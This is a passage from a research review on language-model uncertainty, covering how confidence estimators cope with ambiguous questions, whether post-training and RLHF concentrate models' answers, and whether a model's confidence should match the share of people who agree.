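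| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | Whether the reply is valid | 0 | 0.64 (TriviaQA) | 0.42 (all of AmbigQA) |

The models and questions differ between rows, so only the direction of change within each row is comparable, and the last row also compares two different datasets. In the three studies that scored validity, the estimator got worse under ambiguity but remained clearly better than chance. The evidence therefore supports the claim that uncertainty estimators fail under ambiguity when the target is the distance from an answer distribution, but only that they become less reliable when the target is whether a reply is acceptable.

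Goloburda and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because their questions come in matched versions. All 16 methods they tested did worse when several answers were valid, and the score for stated confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26. All 16 also did worse when the researchers mixed single-answer questions with versions that lacked necessary context, for which only asking for clarification counted as correct. Semantic entropy scored 0.44 on that mixture. The consistency of full lists on MAQA remains the main exception to the decline.

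Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to fix the estimators by predicting how ambiguous each question is and having an error predictor treat ambiguous and clear questions differently. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the rejection score of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. The gain was much smaller, from 0.56 to 0.57, when the predictor already used all six uncertainty measures they tested.

Information about ambiguity probably did not produce all of these gains. Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels did. In an extreme case on TriviaQA, one measure rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with predicted ambiguity and stayed at 0.20 with the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because graded predictions are more useful than yes-or-no labels. Their ambiguity predictor may also pick up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. In addition, they chose their settings using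 the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they reported results, which tends to inflate the scores.

All the scores in the table depend only on how an estimator ranks answers. Halving all of a model's confidences would leave its scores unchanged, though its calibration could be much worse. The underconfidence described at the start of this section shows up only in studies that also compare average confidence with accuracy, as Wang and colleagues do.

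### Ambiguity that depends on what the model knows

A model may have learned about only one of the two *Jungle Book* films. Tang and colleagues argue that the question is then ambiguous in the world but not for that model. They define a question's ambiguity for a model as the number of valid answers it can reliably give once someone specifies the reading. Larger models could give more of these answers, though even the best fell well short of the full number on AmbigQA. Similarly, the larger models in MACE had more candidate answers and lost more confidence.

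Their method for finding these answers, CircleClar, has four steps:

1. Ask the model several times for all plausible answers to the original question, and merge those with the same meaning.
2. For each candidate, have the model write a more specific question to which that candidate would be the only answer.
3. Put each specific question to the model several times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most common reply and its share reaches a set threshold.

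If a model proposes Holloway, for example, it might write the question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" and should then answer "Holloway" again. If the candidate is wrong, the model often won't repeat it. But Tang and colleagues point out that a model that consistently repeats a factual error will pass.

Each method's answers were compared with a reference set of the valid answers that the model could give. The measure was F1, which combines the share of proposed answers that are in the reference set with the share of the reference set that the method found. CircleClar had the highest F1 in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On AmbigQA, it scored 46% with Qwen3-30B, against 25% for asking the model once for all plausible answers. CircleClar's extra steps added little with GPT-5.5, the strongest model, where the scores were 49% and 47%.

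Under Tang and colleagues' rule, the model should abstain if the set is empty, answer if it contains one answer and ask for clarification if it contains more. CircleClar followed this rule better overall than models that chose an action directly, even when the prompt explained the rule.

The rule is a fair test of whether a model uses what it knows, but it can serve the user badly. Under the rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film's cast should answer "Scarlett Johansson", even to someone who means the 1967 film. If the model knows that an earlier film exists, as it might well, it would do better to say which film its answer refers to. Tang and colleagues note that their definition leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. Scoring a model against its own knowledge also makes a model that knows less appear to face fewer ambiguous questions. Researchers still need the full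 set of readings to find out whether users get the answer they want.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Even a model that recognises an ambiguous question may answer it without mentioning the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models gave an answer more than 95% of the time in most conditions. Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of ambiguous questions.

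Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. With the passages, the models also asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable without showing what the user meant.

The evidence that models rarely ask for clarification is stronger than the evidence that they can recognize when they should. Most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels 70% of all questions ambiguous, regardless of content, will identify 70% of the ambiguous ones without distinguishing them from the clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi,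 Castellucci and colleagues) likewise describes earlier attempts to detect ambiguity by prompting as mostly no better than guessing.

The models also differed from people in the kinds of ambiguity they identified. On the questions they correctly labeled ambiguous, they more often identified a name shared by several people or things, and less often identified unclear scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

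Su and Cardie sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. A reply that gave both Holloway and Johansson with their films would presumably count as a plain answer, even though it handles the ambiguity well. The ten models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask clarifying questions more often.

The usual way of scoring AmbigQA gives models no reason to ask for clarification. Any valid answer counts as correct, so "Scarlett Johansson" gets full credit whichever film the user meant, while a clarifying question gets none. Goloburda and colleagues accept only a request for clarification on their underspecified questions, so a reply that answers each reading separately may get no credit. A fairer test would give credit for both kinds of reply and check the model's confidence in each answer against the reading that answer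 belongs to.

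## Does RLHF make models worse on inherently uncertain questions?

RLHF may discourage minority answers to questions that divide people. If most people prefer one answer, a model gets more reward by always giving that answer than by giving each answer as often as people do. Many researchers therefore suspect that RLHF worsens a model's calibration on such questions.

The evidence partly supports the idea that RLHF makes models worse on these questions. Post-training concentrates a model's answers on fewer options in almost every comparison with a base model, but instruction tuning without RLHF does this too. The larger post-trained models are also usually better than base models at estimating how people's answers are split, if they can write the estimate down.

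### How a reward concentrates answers

Suppose 60% of people answer A to a question and 40% answer B. If a base model's training text contains the answers in the same proportions, a prediction of 60/40 has an average log score of 0.97 bits, compared with 1.42 for 90/10 and 2.67 for 99/1. Pretraining minimises this score, so it heavily penalises a model for leaving out any answer that people give.

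RLHF instead trains a model to give replies that get a high score $r$ from a reward model, which has learned to score replies from people's comparisons. In the standard version, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. If 60% of people would answer A and 40% would answer B, and everyone prefers the reply they would have given, A scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ more than B. A model that maximised this score alone would always answer A, because every B would lower its average.

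Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the trained model's, training maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence uses natural logarithms. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

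$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For a model that starts at 60/40, this gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Even with $\beta = 1$, the model ends up more one-sided than the people it learned from, because the majority counts once in the starting probabilities and again in the reward. The reward model in this example has learned the 60/40 split exactly, so the concentration comes from maximising its score. If both answers had the same reward, the penalty would keep the model at 60/40.

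Instruction tuning can also concentrate answers, through a different mechanism. It normally uses the same log score as pretraining, but on a much narrower set of example responses. If 95% of the examples answer a certain kind of question with A, the model learns to answer A about 95% of the time.

Both routes affect the answer a model gives when asked the question directly. Estimating what percentage of people would choose A or B is a different task, and raters may well reward an accurate "60% and 40%". The mechanism therefore predicts that RLHF will make a model's repeated answers less varied, but not that it will make written estimates of public opinion worse.

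### GPT-4's loss of calibration

Much of the concern goes back to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. After post-training, they matched much less closely.

Concentration could produce this result. Suppose a base model gives its best answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. If post-training raises that probability to 0.92 without making the answer right more often, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 0.32. The GPT-4 result covers only token probabilities, though, and it doesn't show what happens on questions where people disagree, because each exam question had one right answer.

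### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models on questions that divide people. It converts 20 datasets of human answers into a common multiple-choice format and tests 45 models. The datasets include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, ChaosNLI, DICES and the Moral Machine, along with personality tests, ratings of jokes, choices between gambles and quiz questions. In one question, a train will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two. The model has to predict what share of a described group would divert the train.

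The main set has 7,167 such questions about broad populations, such as American crowd workers. Another 6,343 concern narrower groups, such as people of a certain age or religion. If $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the uniform distribution, the score for one question is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than a uniform guess scores 0. The score divides a prediction's error by the error of a uniform guess, which is zero when people's answers split evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.35, a prediction that is off by 0.21 scores 40.

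The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and the best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.90. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. More reasoning made little difference. A reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens lowered Claude's score to 39.46, while more reasoning raised o4-mini's from 27.77 to 28.99.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, a label that also covers models with later RLHF or RLVR. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly across the options. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement. The gain was smaller on questions where people were more divided and reached zero near a normalised entropy of 0.8. Above that, post-training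 lowered the score. With two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so the 60/40 question above is well inside the range where base models did better.

The correlation between human entropy and the gain was −0.942, but it describes averages over groups of questions, which are much less noisy than individual results. A regression on individual predictions, which also accounted for the model and dataset, explained only 17% of the variation in error. But it showed the same pattern, in which base models' errors fell and tuned models' errors rose as people became more divided.

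Hu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises the version with the human distribution first, which forces a model to cover every answer, while RLHF minimises a version with the model first, which lets it settle on one. This can't be the whole explanation. Both versions are smallest when the model matches its target exactly, so direction matters only when the model can't match it. On the 60/40 question, the target set by the penalised reward is itself too one-sided, so a model that matched it perfectly would also be too one-sided. The theory also leaves out instruction tuning, which uses the same version of the divergence as pretraining.

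### How a uniform guess can produce the same pattern

The falling gain doesn't prove that base models have learned more about how opinion divides, because any flat forecast scores well when people are almost evenly split, as happened in the study by Ni and colleagues. If people split 40/30/30, a uniform guess has a total variation distance (TVD) of only 0.07 from their answers.

In a hypothetical comparison, one forecaster always gives each of three options one third. The other always identifies the most popular answer correctly but gives it 75% and the other two 12.5% each.

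| People's answers | Normalised entropy | TVD of uniform guess | TVD of 75% forecast | Gain from the 75% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/5/5 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 70/15/15 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 50/25/25 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 40/30/30 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.35 | −0.28 |

The gain falls and turns negative just as it does in SimBench, although the uniform forecaster uses no information about any question. Some base models had overall scores close to such a forecaster's. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 1.21 before post-training and 16.56 after. The base version may have done well on divided questions simply because its probabilities were fairly flat. Rank correlations would show whether base models at least put the options in the right order, but Hu and colleagues tabulate them only for tuned models.

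The result does reveal a fault in the tuned models, which evidently don't spread their estimates evenly enough across the possible answers when a question divides people. A model that could identify such questions would spread its estimates more evenly on them and easily match a uniform guess.

### Two methods in one comparison

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues also measured base and tuned models differently. They used token probabilities for base models, but asked tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option (a verbalised distribution). Any difference between the base and tuned versions of a model therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of the measurement method.

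SimBench chose its methods after a direct test in which every tuned model did much worse with token probabilities than with written percentages, often scoring far below zero. Post-training would have looked much more harmful if SimBench had used token probabilities for both the base and tuned models. The overall benefit of tuning in SimBench therefore depends on asking for the distribution as written percentages.

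This also affects Hu and colleagues' attempt to separate the causes. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate quantity, here the entropy of the model's prediction, and the rest. Post-training raised the score by 4.72 points on average. They estimate that lower entropy reduced the score by 1.74 points and that other effects raised it by 6.46, a gain they attribute mainly to better instruction following.

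The split is useful as a rough description but not as a clean causal estimate. All tuned models wrote percentages and no ordinary base model did, so the 6.46 points include the benefit of that better method. The analysis also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question, but according to the paper's main result, it should help when people disagree and hurt when they agree.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

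Researchers can test concentration without opinion data by telling a model exactly which distribution to follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. In 200 separate calls, they asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they told it to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it never chose 2, 3 or 4, but it gave the same number in all 200 calls.

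A language model can answer A 70% of the time without its own source of randomness, because the software around it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The model only has to give A a probability of 0.7. But the logits for A and B were 14.75 apart, which means odds of about 2.5 million to one. Raising the temperature can't realistically fix this, because it would take a temperature of about 17 to bring those odds down to 70/30, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

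Jang and colleagues also had the model write a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the model always answered A.

They then compared base models with their tuned versions on five target distributions. The table gives the average TVD between the stated distribution and the distribution of 200 answers.

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
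|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable, each with an error above 0.20 on both uneven distributions over five options. After tuning, Llama's error on the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02, but the average error rose in all three families. A repeat with a different random seed gave the same order. Mistral is the most relevant to the question about RLHF because its developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning (another name for instruction tuning) without RLHF.

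Prompts were a possible alternative explanation. The base models saw three worked examples, while the tuned models got the plain request in a chat format. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

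For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.459 at $\alpha = 1$ (the released model) and 0.519 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The error for OLMo-2 7B rose less, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410 at the same values of $\alpha$.

More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model with further pretraining on additional text, mostly code, and no instruction tuning. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

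### Choosing a random number

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compares both versions of each model using token probabilities. Ansari asked open models for a random integer from 1 to $N$ and calculated the probability of every possible answer, so his results contain no sampling error. For each integer, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the probability of answering "1" would include part of the probability of answering "17".

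Both the base and tuned versions gave usable answers in 15 pairs, and the tuned version was further from uniform in all 15. When the models chose a number from 1 to 30, the increase in total variation distance (TVD) from uniform ranged from 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.831 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Gemma model chose 17 with a probability of almost 1, which put its TVD at 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967. The base version of OLMo-2 7B was nearly uniform, with a TVD of 0.063, but its tuned version reached 0.520.

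The tuned models' favourite number varied and couldn't be predicted from the base model. The probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten pairs and fell in five. More generally, base models chose the first and last numbers less often than the others, and tuned models almost never chose them. Unlike base models, tuned models also avoided multiples of 10. The usual discarding of improbable tokens before sampling added only about 0.035 to the TVD, so the concentration was already in the models' probabilities.

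This is strong evidence that post-training concentrates token probabilities in small open models. But Ansari tested no models above 8 billion parameters and didn't separate RLHF from other kinds of tuning. The prompts for base and post-trained models also differed somewhat, because base models had to continue a list of examples. Finally, picking a random number is an arbitrary choice, and its uncertainty doesn't come from people's differing values, so the same training might affect answers to a question about gun laws differently.

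### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model can concentrate its answers and still have information about how answers are distributed. Jang and colleagues compared eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time with two ways of asking for the whole distribution. The single-answer methods had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt described the model's bias or included examples. The error was 0.03 when GPT-4o wrote a list of answers in the right proportions or stated the probabilities.

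The contrast is less impressive because the prompt had already stated the correct distribution, so the model could describe it by doing little more than repeating it. A test on 100 OpinionQA questions is more informative, since the prompt didn't contain the survey results. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a TVD of 0.46 from the real survey. Asking it once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22.

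Badly chosen descriptions could have explained the difference, so the researchers repeated the test with characteristics taken from people who had answered each question, and the error was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where direct estimates were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers. Direct estimates were also more accurate for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

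In a separate check, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 repetitions. That isn't wrong in itself, since a real person might also give the same answer every time. But people who share all six characteristics often disagree, so a model that gives them all the same answer leaves out every opinion except the group's most common one.

Varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the description between calls reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Shuffling can make a model look undecided without making it more accurate, but here some of the added variation was informative. The simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans matched the survey better, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Asking for the distribution directly was still much more accurate.

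### How much of the effect comes from RLHF?

OLMo-2 is useful here because its developers released the model after each stage of training. The base model goes through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and is a simpler alternative to RLHF with a similar objective. Jang and colleagues measured sampling error at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter version, and Hu and colleagues tested the stages of three model sizes on SimBench.

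| Stage | Sampling error, 7B (lower is better) | SimBench, 7B (higher is better) | SimBench, 13B | SimBench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 2.56 | 13.83 | 15.90 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 | −11.36 | −20.54 | 11.28 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | −19.62 | 9.42 | 19.80 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | −21.36 | 9.59 | 18.32 |

Sampling error rose by 0.085 during instruction tuning, 0.090 during DPO and 0.031 during RLVR. DPO, the preference training stage, therefore accounts for a little under half of the total increase in this model. We can't treat that as RLHF's general share because each stage starts from the result of the one before. DPO might have had a larger or smaller effect on a model that hadn't gone through instruction tuning.

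The SimBench scores follow a different pattern. From instruction tuning onwards, they are all based on the models' written percentage estimates of how people answer, so those stages are comparable with each other. The drop between the base and instruction-tuned models is harder to interpret because the method changed at that point. DPO, the preference training stage, lowered the 7B model's score but raised the 13B model's by 30 points and the 32B model's by 8.5. RLVR changed the two larger models' scores little, which adds to the doubts about Ni and colleagues' suggestion that it weakens the prediction of disagreement.

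A model's tuning data may matter more than the tuning method. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary tuned version. Unlike the ordinary version, it did better on questions where people were more divided. Its training data contained many different people's choices, so reproducing their variety lowered its training loss, which doesn't happen when a model is instruction-tuned on one approved reply per prompt.

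Post-training may also have an effect unrelated to entropy. The five best SimBench models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training stops models from representing attitudes their developers discourage. This explanation is plausible, but all five models were tuned, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

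### Reward models on divided items

The 60/40 example assumed a perfect reward model, but reward models seem to be less accurate when people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of replies to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example by either rating a single reply or choosing the better of two. Language models, reward models and automated judges all matched the human ratings less well on replies that divided the raters, even when the replies were of similar overall quality.

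Part of this decline is probably unavoidable, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the raters disagree. Any real errors in the reward model could still do considerable damage, because a weak penalty magnifies them. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.2$, the correct reward difference of 0.41 gives A a probability of 92%. If the reward model estimates the difference as 0.8, the probability rises to 99%. If it scores B higher by 0.2, the probability of A falls to 36%, and the model usually gives the minority's answer.

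*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for claiming that language models give very similar replies to open-ended requests. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to the same request from one model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this threshold is too easy to reach. Among pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% also exceeded 0.8. The original study also had no human comparison, so we don't know how similar people's replies would have been.

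Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that some replies are highly concentrated. In their own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. But without a comparison with the models' base versions, such figures don't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the finding about reward models, which they didn't examine.

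### Newer and larger models

The evidence about training comes mostly from small or older models. The comparisons by Jang and colleagues and by Ansari use models with at most 8 billion parameters. SimBench includes pairs of models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it measures the two versions in each pair by different methods.

Jang and colleagues checked whether newer tuned models still concentrate their answers. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, a DeepSeek chat model and Llama 3.3 70B for a random number from 1 to 100. Each model favoured a different number, and the five numbers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The problem therefore persists in models newer than GPT-4o. But the researchers had no matching base models for this test, so it can't show whether pretraining, RLHF or another stage of training is mainly responsible in models of this size.

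## Should a model's confidence match the share of people who agree?

Most of the scores above measure how far a model's probabilities are from people's votes. That is reasonable when the model's task is to predict the votes. It is less obvious that a model's confidence in an answer should equal the share of people who give it. That depends on what makes an answer to the question correct.

### The case for matching people

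Many categories have no sharp boundary. No measurement shows where a harsh comment becomes toxic, for example. If there is no fact about toxicity beyond how people apply the word, a model can only be right about how they apply it. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all be right. She also cites an older suggestion that, without a real ground truth, it is more useful to ask whether an answer is acceptable than whether it is right.

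Majority labels also remove minority views from the data. If 30% of annotators call a comment toxic but it is labeled "harmless", a model trained on that label learns to be confident that the 30% are wrong. Some researchers instead discard items that annotators disagree on, but Plank objects that this wastes data and can make models worse.

Baan and colleagues (2022) apply this view by requiring that a calibration measure rate any classifier that predicts the human vote distribution as perfectly calibrated. The usual calibration error fails this requirement because it rates their oracle, which predicts that distribution, as miscalibrated.

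These arguments show that the majority label is a poor target for divided items, but not that the vote distribution is the right target for every question. Baan and colleagues assume that each item has a distribution from which annotators draw their labels, and they treat that distribution as the truth. How well this works depends on whether the item is a factual question, an ambiguous sentence or a moral dispute.

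### A fact most people get wrong

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes. According to *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), a blog post about the study, only 33% of a group of MIT students correctly answered no.

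A model that matched these votes would give "yes" a probability of 67%. That figure correctly predicts the share of students who say yes, but a well-informed model should be almost certain that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

Agreement is still evidence about the capital, but the share alone doesn't show what it is evidence for. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. The majority says yes either way. If six out of ten people then say yes, the odds that Philadelphia is not the capital rise by a factor of

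$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^{4} \approx 22$$

A 60% majority for "yes" is therefore strong evidence for "no", because a true "yes" would have attracted more votes.

On a factual question, informed people's answers should count for more, but those people can be hard to identify. In the Philadelphia example, people who answered yes were about as confident as people who answered no, so weighting the votes by confidence did not change the result.

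Experts on a panel can also make the same mistake. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 90 artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

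### A sentence with two readings

Plank gives an example of an indirect reply. One person asks, "Hey. Everything ok?" and the other answers, "I'm just mad at my agent." The reply could mean "yes, it's nothing serious" or "no, I'm upset".

Here people's understanding partly determines which answer is correct, because words get their meaning from how speakers use and understand them. If almost every fluent speaker took the reply as a yes, it would ordinarily mean yes. If 60% take it as a yes and 40% as a no, that split is much of what we mean by calling the reply ambiguous.

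The speaker meant something in particular, and if she meant no, the 60% of listeners who heard a yes misunderstood her. Their share matches the probability that she meant yes only if people who say such things mean yes about 60% of the time. Someone who knows her or can hear her tone may have a much better estimate. A linguist may notice a reading that others missed, but expertise doesn't make an unusual reading the ordinary one.

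The split also says little about how sure any single listener is. Let $p_i$ be the chance that listener $i$ would answer "yes" if we could ask again with no memory of the first answer, and $\bar{p}$ the average over all listeners. The variance of the votes then has two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{doubt within people}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{differences between people}}$$

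For a 60–40 split, the total variance is 0.24. If every listener would say yes 60% of the time, all of it comes from individual doubt. If 60% of listeners are certain of yes and 40% are certain of no, all of it comes from disagreement between listeners. The two groups can't be told apart from one vote per person, so a model that matches the votes has not necessarily captured anyone's uncertainty.

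Researchers can distinguish individual doubt from disagreement within a group by asking each person for a probability, or by letting people mark every answer they find reasonable. They can then test a model's estimates of the two separately.

### A moral dispute

Suppose 70% of a group would divert the train in the SimBench question, so that it kills two people instead of five. It doesn't follow that a model should be 70% confident that diverting the train is right, whatever one thinks morality is:

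- If moral questions have answers that don't depend on opinion, the votes are at most evidence. Unlike with state capitals, nobody can check the voters against an answer key to find out how good that evidence is.
- If "right" means accepted by most of the group, diverting the train is right for this group, and the model should be nearly certain of that rather than 70% confident.
- If moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, 70% isn't the probability of anything except a person's giving that answer.

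Past attitudes to slavery are another reason for caution about matching confidence to agreement. In many societies, most free citizens accepted slavery. A model could have predicted the share who did so accurately, but if it had used that share as its moral confidence, it would have judged slavery probably permissible.

The choice of population also matters, since a pooled distribution can misrepresent the groups within it. Using a separate reference distribution for each group, as in GlobalOpinionQA, solves this for forecasting, though each distribution then rests on fewer votes. It leaves open which group a chatbot should use when someone asks whether to divert the train without naming a group.

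A panel of experts has a limited role too. Many moral disputes depend partly on facts, such as what a policy would do, and informed judges should count for more on those facts. But to select people for their good moral judgement, we would first have to decide which moral judgements are good. Rating a comment's toxicity takes both knowledge and judgement. People from the group that a comment attacks may recognise a coded insult that others miss. Their votes may also deserve extra weight on how offensive a comment must be to count as toxic, but for reasons of fairness rather than knowledge.

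### Keeping both meanings of a probability

A single number can't serve as both the model's confidence and its forecast of people's votes. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan and colleagues argue that a trustworthy and fair system needs to signal when it is likely to be wrong and also represent the different ways people understand a text.

An ordinary classifier's probabilities are poorly suited to expressing uncertainty about the network's own weights. Training searches for the one setting of the weights that best predicts the labels, with some adjustments to prevent overfitting, but it does not make the network represent uncertainty about whether that setting is right. The same training can teach a network how labels vary, but most datasets record only one label per item. Any spread in the probabilities may then come from the network's limits rather than from anything it learned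 about how people disagree.

This is why Baan and colleagues propose estimating the risk of error separately. Besides a module trained to predict mistakes, they suggest measuring how far a new item is from the training data, or training several networks and comparing them. Suppose three networks estimate the share of people who would call a comment toxic:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
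|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 61% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Comment B | 95% | 60% | 25% | 60% |

The forecast is 60% for both comments, but the networks disagree about comment B, which is a reason not to rely on that forecast. Their agreement on comment A is weaker evidence that its forecast is reliable, because networks with similar training can share the same error.

Khurana and colleagues' abstention method compares a classifier with an estimate of the crowd, but this comparison isn't enough. If both split 50–50, the distance between them is zero, so the system would give an answer even though neither favours either option. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested a version that accounts for the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, so that the system abstains in such cases.

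A chatbot could simply report two numbers:

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Forecast of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Almost 0% for yes | 67% of MIT students say yes |
| Does "I'm just mad at my agent" mean yes? | Chance that the speaker meant yes | Share of listeners who take it as yes |
| Should one divert the train? | No agreed way to score it | Share of a stated group who would divert it |

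Researchers can test every forecast in the last column by asking people. To test the model's confidence, they need an answer key for the first question and the speaker's own account for the second. For the third, they would have to assume a moral standard to score it.

Baan and colleagues acknowledge that good calibration over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction deserves trust. They also knew of no study that had tested whether models with better calibration scores serve users better.

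### Checking whether estimates fit together

Some tests need neither votes nor an answer key. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of people would call a comment toxic and, in a separate conversation, that 45% would call it not toxic. If everyone must choose one or the other, the shares should add up to 100%, but these add up to 115%, so at least one estimate is off by 7.5 percentage points or more. Lowering both by 7.5 points, to 62.5% and 37.5%, would reduce their combined squared error by about 0.011, whatever the true shares are.

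A model's estimates for groups can also be checked against its estimate for the whole population. Suppose a model estimates that 58% of adults support a law, but that 60% of women and 44% of men do. If the two groups are equally large, the group estimates imply a total of 52%, so at least one of the three estimates must be wrong by 3 points or more.

Researchers can reword a question without changing its meaning and check whether the model's confidence stays the same. Any change is a fault if the question is factual, but it may not be if the model is forecasting public opinion, because people's answers can change with the wording. A model that correctly predicts such a shift would look inconsistent in a test that requires the same confidence for both wordings.

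Coherence tests can prove that some of a model's numbers are wrong, but not that any of them are right. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is coherent in the toxicity example and under any rewording. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) makes the same distinction in testing whether models recognise true and false statements that they wrote themselves about films and books. A model that fails isn't self-consistent, but a self-consistent model can still be inaccurate.

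### Asking people to predict each other

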